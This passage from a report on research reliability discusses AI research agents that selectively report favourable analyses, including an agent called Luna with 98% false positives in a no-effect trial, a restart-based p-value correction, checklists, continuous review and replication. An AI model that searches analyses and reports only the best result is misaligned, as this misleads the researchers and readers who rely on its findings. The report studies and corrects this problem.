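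It also wrongly flagged 27% of the projects that had no selective reporting. If only one project in ten had the problem, about four in five of the flagged projects would be false alarms, so a person would need to check each one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. These would reveal a search within one run, but a researcher could still run the agent 50 times and submit only the log of the best run.

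Researchers can also restart an agent and give it different data, which isn't possible with a person who has already seen the results. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value:

1. Draw many small random samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. Call a sample favourable if its p-value is at or below the one the agent originally reported.
2. Restart the agent on some favourable samples and some unfavourable ones, with the same instructions.
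3. Record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call this share a for favourable samples and b for the others.

The corrected value is

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If the agent ignores the results when it chooses, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. Suppose instead that it reports p = 0.01 and makes the same choice on 10% of favourable samples (a) but 0.5% of the others (b). The corrected p-value is then 0.001/(0.001 + 0.00495), or about 0.17.

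In the trial with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It required up to 640 extra agent runs per result and missed more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected this 79% of the time, while the corrected test detected an effect 49% of the time. The correction also assumes that nobody revised the instructions after seeing results. Where new data are available, a planned test on them is simpler.

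### Checklists, shared review and replication

Several groups want to build these checks into publication. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for benchmark creators. Its items include defining what the benchmark measures, sampling questions that represent the whole task, and checking any automated grading for errors and bias. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, to add disclosure of causal assumptions to their submission checklists. They acknowledge that authors might respond with stock phrases, and say reviewers would have to look for real assumptions and real tests of them.

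A checklist is applied once, but people often discover problems with a finding after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs a task. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Such differences are common, as the thousands of circuits for one behaviour in GPT-2 small showed.

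In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed continuous review on a shared website. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms at any time, and get credit for them. They would also debate guidelines on the site, such as requiring a comparison with random networks, and revise them as evidence accumulated. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and alert everyone following the claim if one of these turned out to be wrong.

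For large searches, the failed attempts would be the most useful part, because they would reveal some of the searches in other laboratories that nobody can currently count. But the proposal is still a plan, and Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered the users it depends on. It would reveal little about missing results if only a few people used it, as with a voluntary trial register.

Replication is further along. Lan and colleagues mention journals that collect reproductions or negative results, and Second Look Research, a project that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. They also think incentives discourage replication, because checking someone else's work takes time and brings much less prestige than a new paper.

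### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers think practical results matter more than formal checks, so if steering makes a model behave better, it may not matter whether the explanation is correct. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "better" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. A test of usefulness is also a measurement, so a team that tries 110 combinations and reports the one that steered best needs to test that combination on new data.

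The practical view is most convincing when the goal is to build something and the effect is large, as with the largest accuracy gain Hundia and colleagues got from steering. It is much less convincing for a claim that a model notices injected concepts. No product depends on that ability, so a false claim could go undetected for years.

Better methods can remove errors that no correction for multiple tests would catch. Baumann and colleagues found fewer wrong conclusions with larger models. Lin and Liu found that causal assumptions were missing, a problem that a smaller p-value would not fix. For many published findings, a better comparison is probably more urgent than a stricter threshold, although every new method also adds settings to search.

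Lin and Liu also address researchers who see interpretability as engineering. Their requirement applies only to causal claims, so these researchers can avoid it by describing what their method does without claiming to know why it works.
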